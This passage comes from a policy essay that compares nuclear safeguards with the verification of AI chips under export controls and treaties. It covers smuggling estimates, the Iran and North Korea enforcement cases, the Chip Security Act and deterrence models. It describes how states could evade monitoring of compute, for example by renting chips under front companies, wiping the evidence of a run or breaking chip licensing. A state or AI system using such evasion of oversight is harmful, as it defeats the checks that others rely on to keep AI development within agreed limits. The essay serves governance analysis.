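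Electricity records might be more revealing. At Tarmiya, the power supply exposed the site because it did not fit the declared purpose. An inspector who knew a building's power supply and stated use could look for the same mismatch, although the state would probably control the records. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, supplier records and financial audits as supplements to their six layers, because a determined state could get around each of them. They give the example of an underwater data centre, which a satellite might miss, but very few companies know how to build one, and someone at one of those companies might reveal it.

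Inspectors would also benefit from learning about new data centres early. Before 1992, states had to give the IAEA design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. Under the revised rule, they must provide it as soon as they decide to build the plant. Inspectors who visit during construction can look for rooms missing from the plans. This would help at data centres too, because a hidden hall inside a declared site could share its power and cooling.

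### Smuggled and home-made chips

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a register could miss. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions through front companies and third countries. In the 2025 CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, which is more than the illustrative site holds. If that many chips worked together at the speed of the illustrative chip, they could complete the forbidden run in about two days.

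The width of the range matters more than the median, because nobody outside the trade knows the number to within a factor of ten, and a state needs only 3,000 chips for a three-month run. These chips would not count as undeclared in the safeguards sense, because China has not promised to report them. Under an agreement, China could declare them all and comply fully. But the other parties would have no independent total to compare with the declaration, and might suspect that China had not declared them all.

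China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. An error of 10 per cent would be a good result for an outside estimate of such a total, but it would amount to 60,000 chips. Even at half the speed of the illustrative chip, that many could supply ten secret sites, each able to complete the run in 96 days.

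Sales records from foreign suppliers cannot narrow this gap, so inspectors would need to count the chips made in Chinese factories. The Chinese government could influence both the factories and their production records. It might also have built a hidden weakness into the chips it declared. Other countries would want the same access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and those governments might be just as reluctant to grant it.

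### Chips in other countries

A state can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. Even if the host country has declared those chips correctly and a location check confirms that they are where they should be, the register would not show who was using them.

Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely, without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

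An agreement between rival states would also have to cover rented chips. Baker and colleagues propose that each data centre declare its large customers and what they computed. A state could get around this by renting 300 chips at each of ten sites under different company names, so inspectors would have to compare customer lists across countries. They would also need the cooperation of every country with large data centres, including those with no interest in the agreement. Comprehensive nuclear agreements already cover material under a state's control anywhere. The parties to a chip agreement would have to decide whether renting a chip counts as controlling it.

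### Which is easier to hide

In some ways, advanced chips are easier for inspectors to account for fully than nuclear material. Uranium is found in ordinary rock, and Iraq extracted some while making fertiliser, but advanced chips come from a small number of factories, which take years to build and depend on machines from a few suppliers. Inspectors can also count chips one by one. Large AI projects may also be harder to hide because they employ many people and use a lot of electricity.

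A state hiding chips has advantages that are at least as important as the inspector's. A secret enrichment plant sheds particles that may still be on the walls years after the work has stopped. A training run leaves no such residue, so once the state has removed the chips and wiped the disks, an inspector may find only an empty room with a large power supply. The room need not be big, since 3,000 accelerators fit in 42 racks at 72 chips per rack.

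The other difficulty is that hospitals, banks, universities and film studios all have legitimate reasons to own AI chips. Few people have an innocent reason to hold highly enriched uranium, so finding it in an undeclared place is alarming in itself. Inspectors who found 3,000 unregistered chips, however, would have to examine what the chips had been used for to tell whether they belonged to a secret programme or to a company that was careless with its paperwork.

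If a state imports all its advanced chips, inspectors can use suppliers' records to work out the most it could be hiding, apart from smuggled and rented chips. If a state has its own chip factories, inspectors can't set that upper limit unless they can count the chips as they are made.

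## Inspection rights and what follows detection

Inspectors cannot count chips in a factory unless a government lets them in, and their findings matter only if other governments act on them. The case for tamper-evident chips therefore depends on two conditions that better chips cannot bring about: someone outside the state's control must be allowed to inspect, and the consequences of being caught must outweigh what the state gains by cheating.

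### From an anomaly to the Security Council

Nuclear inspectors who find a broken seal, or a sample that contradicts a plant's records, first ask the state to explain. Most anomalies go no further. The others can follow a path that the IAEA's Statute and INFCIRC/153 lay down:

1. If the explanation is inadequate, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may include places that inspectors do not normally visit. The state has to agree to the extra access.
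2. If the state refuses, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. The Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay.
3. The Board decides, by a simple majority of the members voting, whether the state has failed to comply with its agreement.
4. After such a finding, the Board calls on the state to put things right and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild, such as stopping technical assistance or suspending the state's membership rights.
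5. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or take other action. This requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, so it does not have to prove diversion. A chip agreement would need the same rule, because a state that erased its meter records or kept inspectors out could otherwise argue that nobody had shown any wrongdoing.

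The same paragraph requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and sets no deadline. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the plant was revealed. By comparison, the forbidden training run at the illustrative site would take 96 days on 3,000 chips.

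The last step, referral to the UN Security Council, is the hardest to transfer to chips. The Council's five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states, so they have never had to fear a referral under safeguards rules. If a chip treaty relied on the Council for punishment, the United States and China could each veto any action against it.

### North Korea: prompt detection, late response

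North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, around 1 per cent of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant, and laboratories testing the wipes found signs of several operations over about three years. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it declared, and nobody outside the country knew how much more.

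In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite photographs of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from these operations. The Agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board gave it a month to reconsider. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution urging North Korea to stay in the treaty, but imposed no sanctions.

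North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, it froze its reactor and its separation plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It then had about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or between three and four significant quantities.

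North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA Board reported the country to the UN Security Council again in February, but the Council took no formal action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the Board's first finding of noncompliance.

Inspectors did their part well in North Korea. They noticed a false declaration within months, although the declared amount was tiny, and in 2002 everyone knew at once that the seals were gone. Other governments then had nearly four years of warning before the nuclear test. They had enough information but disagreed about sanctions and feared a war. The best result was the eight-year freeze, which came from a bargain that gave North Korea something in return for complying.

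The NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea kept its plutonium when it left. A chip treaty with the same clause would let a state wait out the notice period and then use its declared chips as it liked. The treaty would need a rule for chips held by a withdrawing state, such as returning them to the supplier or destroying them under supervision. The state might ignore that rule, but it would then be breaking the treaty openly and could not claim to be exercising a right.

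### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the bombing before the 12-day war ended.

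Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA report of 1 September 2026 that puts Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. But that estimate dates from 13 June 2025, and the Agency cannot establish the stock's current size or location. At Iran's 60 per cent enrichment level, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's published goal was to detect a loss of such material within one month, but by early December 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the stock for almost 18 months.

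Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* recounts. The position in November was little better:

- The IAEA did not know where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that had been among the targets in 2025.
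- Inspectors' only visit in the previous quarter was to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, where they spent 12 to 15 September.
- Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran still professed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed.
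- The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. They said there was no technical obstacle to access, as reported by Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Iran has faced much heavier penalties for its conduct than North Korea did in the 1990s. Besides the bombing, it faces UN sanctions that Britain, France and Germany brought back in September 2025 through an unusual clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. Under that clause, a complaint by a party to the deal would restore the sanctions within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Russia and China refuse to recognise the result, which weakens the sanctions but does not cancel them. Drafters of a chip treaty could copy this clause to make punishment, rather than inaction, the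 Council's default.

Other governments know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the war. Iran had declared the stock, and inspectors verified it regularly until the bombing. A severe response can destroy equipment and still leave the material unaccounted for. The threat of more strikes also gives Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to hide the uranium's location, because an inspector's report could help an attacker choose targets.

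A register of data centres would raise the same fear. If a rival bombed the illustrative site and the state moved the surviving accelerators, inspectors would probably not know how many had survived. The state would need only 3 per cent of them for the 96-day run.

### The wider record

North Korea and Iran are the hard cases in a system that has covered about 180 states. The Board has found only four other states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, Libya and Syria. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and let inspectors verify the result.

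Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews how well verification has worked for nuclear non-proliferation agreements, nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. As of 2023, the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure, and these systems had detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker predecessors did worse. Safeguards without an additional protocol repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

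This is a good record, but it rests on few attempts and would not include an undetected violation. If the states most likely to cheat avoid the strongest system, its record will also look better than it would if they had joined. North Korea never had an additional protocol, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021.

Detecting a violation may not change what the violator does. The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Its on-site inspections stopped in 2001, so it was American intelligence that detected Russia's violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and went on to deploy the missile. Five years of accusations did not reverse the violation, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

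Baker is still fairly optimistic about AI. States have accepted intrusions that once seemed unthinkable. Nearly all disclose where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the two superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the chips used for large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Each of the strongest nuclear systems also grew out of a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system whose powers governments can expand quickly when they want to. The risk is that they may not want to until after a failure, as happened with Iraq.

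### The states that the nuclear model binds least

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are exempt from comprehensive safeguards. They accept inspections only under "voluntary offer agreements" concluded between 1978 and 1989. Each state can exclude anything connected with its defence, and can withdraw facilities it has offered.

The agreements were partly a matter of fairness, because countries such as West Germany and Japan did not want their nuclear industries to bear the burden of inspection while American and British competitors escaped it. The agreements were never meant to show that the five states had no secret military material, since everyone knew they did. For these states, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only the material the agency selected.

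The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both in this group. Both have opened selected buildings to inspectors, but neither has had to account to the IAEA for all its nuclear material. An AI agreement that followed the NPT closely would exempt them from full inspection, which would defeat its purpose. To be fully bound, they would have to accept a level of inspection that they have refused in the nuclear field for half a century.

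Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make advanced chips or the machines and materials for them, have all accepted comprehensive nuclear safeguards for decades. They might find inspections of a chip factory less strange than Washington or Beijing would. For inspections between equals, the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer precedents.

### Three settings for governed chips

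Tamper evidence is worth a different amount in each of three legal settings:

| | Export controls by one country | Agreement between two rivals | Treaty among many states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to inspect | None against the target state; only what buyers and host countries accept | Each side inspects the other | An international body inspects all members |
| What counts as a violation | A chip in a forbidden place or forbidden hands | Breaking the agreed limits | Breaking the agreed limits, or failing to declare |
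| Likely response | Prosecution of smugglers; loss of future supply | The other side leaves and resumes its own work | A finding by a board, then sanctions |
| Main gap | The state may already be cut off | Chips in other countries | Slow decisions, vetoes and states that do not join |

Under export controls, the United States can detect that a chip has stopped responding from Malaysia, but it cannot enter a Chinese laboratory to check whether someone has opened it. Tamper evidence that an inspector must see in person is almost useless there. A remote signal, such as a missing reply, still works and can lead investigators to the company that resold the chip.

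An agreement between rivals could give much better access. The 1987 missile treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it. This arrangement would also suit a chip factory well. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, let each side inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year.

Neither treaty needed the Security Council, because each side could punish the other by resuming what it had given up. This threat is credible, but carrying it out restarts the race the agreement was meant to stop. The threat also works only if the injured side can catch up in time, as Gan's model of a pause requires. Inspectors can also lose access when political relations worsen. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

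### The US Chip Security Act

Only the first of the three settings is close to becoming law, through the Chip Security Act, which would make exported AI chips traceable. The House version dates from May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

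On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address remote use of such chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines. Beijing had condemned all three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

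Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. The final wording may differ, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out how such a law would work. The Department of Commerce would have to act in stages:

| Time after the law takes effect | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress recommending security mechanisms |
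| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| 2 years | Assess stronger mechanisms, then repeat yearly for three years |
| Up to 4 years | Require stronger mechanisms, if the first assessment supports them |

The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a statement by a reliable American company that it still controls all the chips, or a location check that times the chip's replies to a trusted server. It does not have to be in the chip. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. It could also keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and require companies to report signs of tampering.

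Two provisions are relevant to the case for tamper evidence. The yearly assessments would have to estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale", which is the figure missing from Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale. But the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip, so the first mechanisms would probably be software, audits and paperwork, which a state laboratory could get around most easily. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive them if they harmed American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

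In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement the requirements. Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

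Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's March text asks for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but predictable audits would lose much of their deterrent effect. Commerce could fix this in its rules without a change to the law.

The harder problem is what follows detection. A violation would breach American export law, so prosecutors could pursue smugglers and dishonest resellers, and the Commerce Department could stop sales to a data centre that lost its chips. These penalties are deterrents for a company in Singapore or Dubai that wants to keep buying. They hardly affect the Chinese state, which the companion bill would already cut off from the best chips. The United States could not then threaten to stop selling those chips to China, so the companion bill would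 weaken the other bill's deterrent against China.

### The dispute over an IAEA for AI

The idea of a treaty among many states drew wide attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. Ian Stewart, a nuclear non-proliferation specialist, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that June that the IAEA might not be the best model. Nuclear safeguards work by measuring and tracking specific physical materials, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

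Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn objected more broadly to the nuclear comparison in *AI Frontiers* in 2025. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Private companies develop it, it spreads easily, and most of its uses are harmless. In their view, the comparison raises false hopes of containment and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. They see bodies such as the one that sets civil aviation standards as better models for those rules.

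Supporters of compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips it needs, can reply to Stewart that chips can play the role for very large training runs that plutonium plays in nuclear safeguards, although this argument weakens as algorithms improve. An inspectorate would cover only the largest clusters, so it would not have to inspect every use of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn rightly say is impossible. Aviation-style standards suit governments that want planes to be safe, so they would offer little protection against a government that wants to train a forbidden model in secret.

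In 2024, Akash Wasil and several colleagues studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, examining each one's powers, governance and response to violations. They drew lessons from all of them, including the need for effective enforcement and for rules that adapt to new technology. Their separate paper on verification includes methods that need no access to the monitored state, such as satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers. An agreement could start with these methods before anyone had agreed to inspections. Borrowing the useful parts of each agreement answers the objection that AI is too unlike nuclear energy, but it leaves open who would punish the United States or China.

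In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a more concrete enforcement mechanism. An International AI Agency would check whether each country regulates advanced AI properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. Supplier countries would impose this penalty without needing a Security Council vote. Countries that depend on imports would have a strong reason to comply, but the threat would put much less pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which increasingly makes its own.

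### When a state breaks the rules openly

In Krieger and Avenhaus's model of deterrence, a state that is caught loses what it hoped to gain. This fits a diversion that inspectors can interrupt, but a state that finishes training an AI model keeps it whether or not anyone finds out. In that case, if d is the gain, b the loss when caught and p the probability of detection, cheating is worth d − pb on average, and the state complies only if p is greater than d/b.

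| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Break-even probability if the state loses the gain | Break-even probability if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as large | 20% | 25% |
| Twice as large | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Half as large | 67% | None is high enough |

In the last row, even certain detection does not deter the government. A government might see its position this way if it thought an advanced model would decide a war, or that a rival was about to build one first. Secrecy would then only slow it down. This is the openly adversarial setting in the CNAS report, and North Korea acted this way when it expelled the inspectors in 2002.

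After removing the seals, North Korea still needed nearly four years to test a device. A government that took over the illustrative site could have its model about three days after sending the inspectors home. No board could meet, find non-compliance and agree on sanctions in that time. Governments imposing sanctions afterwards would have to persuade the state to give up a file that it could copy and hide.

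Physical obstacles could add some delay. If the accelerators stopped working without a fresh licence, the state would have to break into them first, which could take weeks. Network limits that kept the chips in small groups would slow the run as well. Like tamper-proof designs, these measures help by resisting the attacker, and they fail together if the state has found a flaw that all the chips share.

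A warning would still let other governments restart their own research, protect their computer networks and stop shipments of chips and spare parts. But if the chips only recorded tampering, they would not interrupt the run, and anyone who wanted to stop it within those three days would have to cut off power to the site or attack it.
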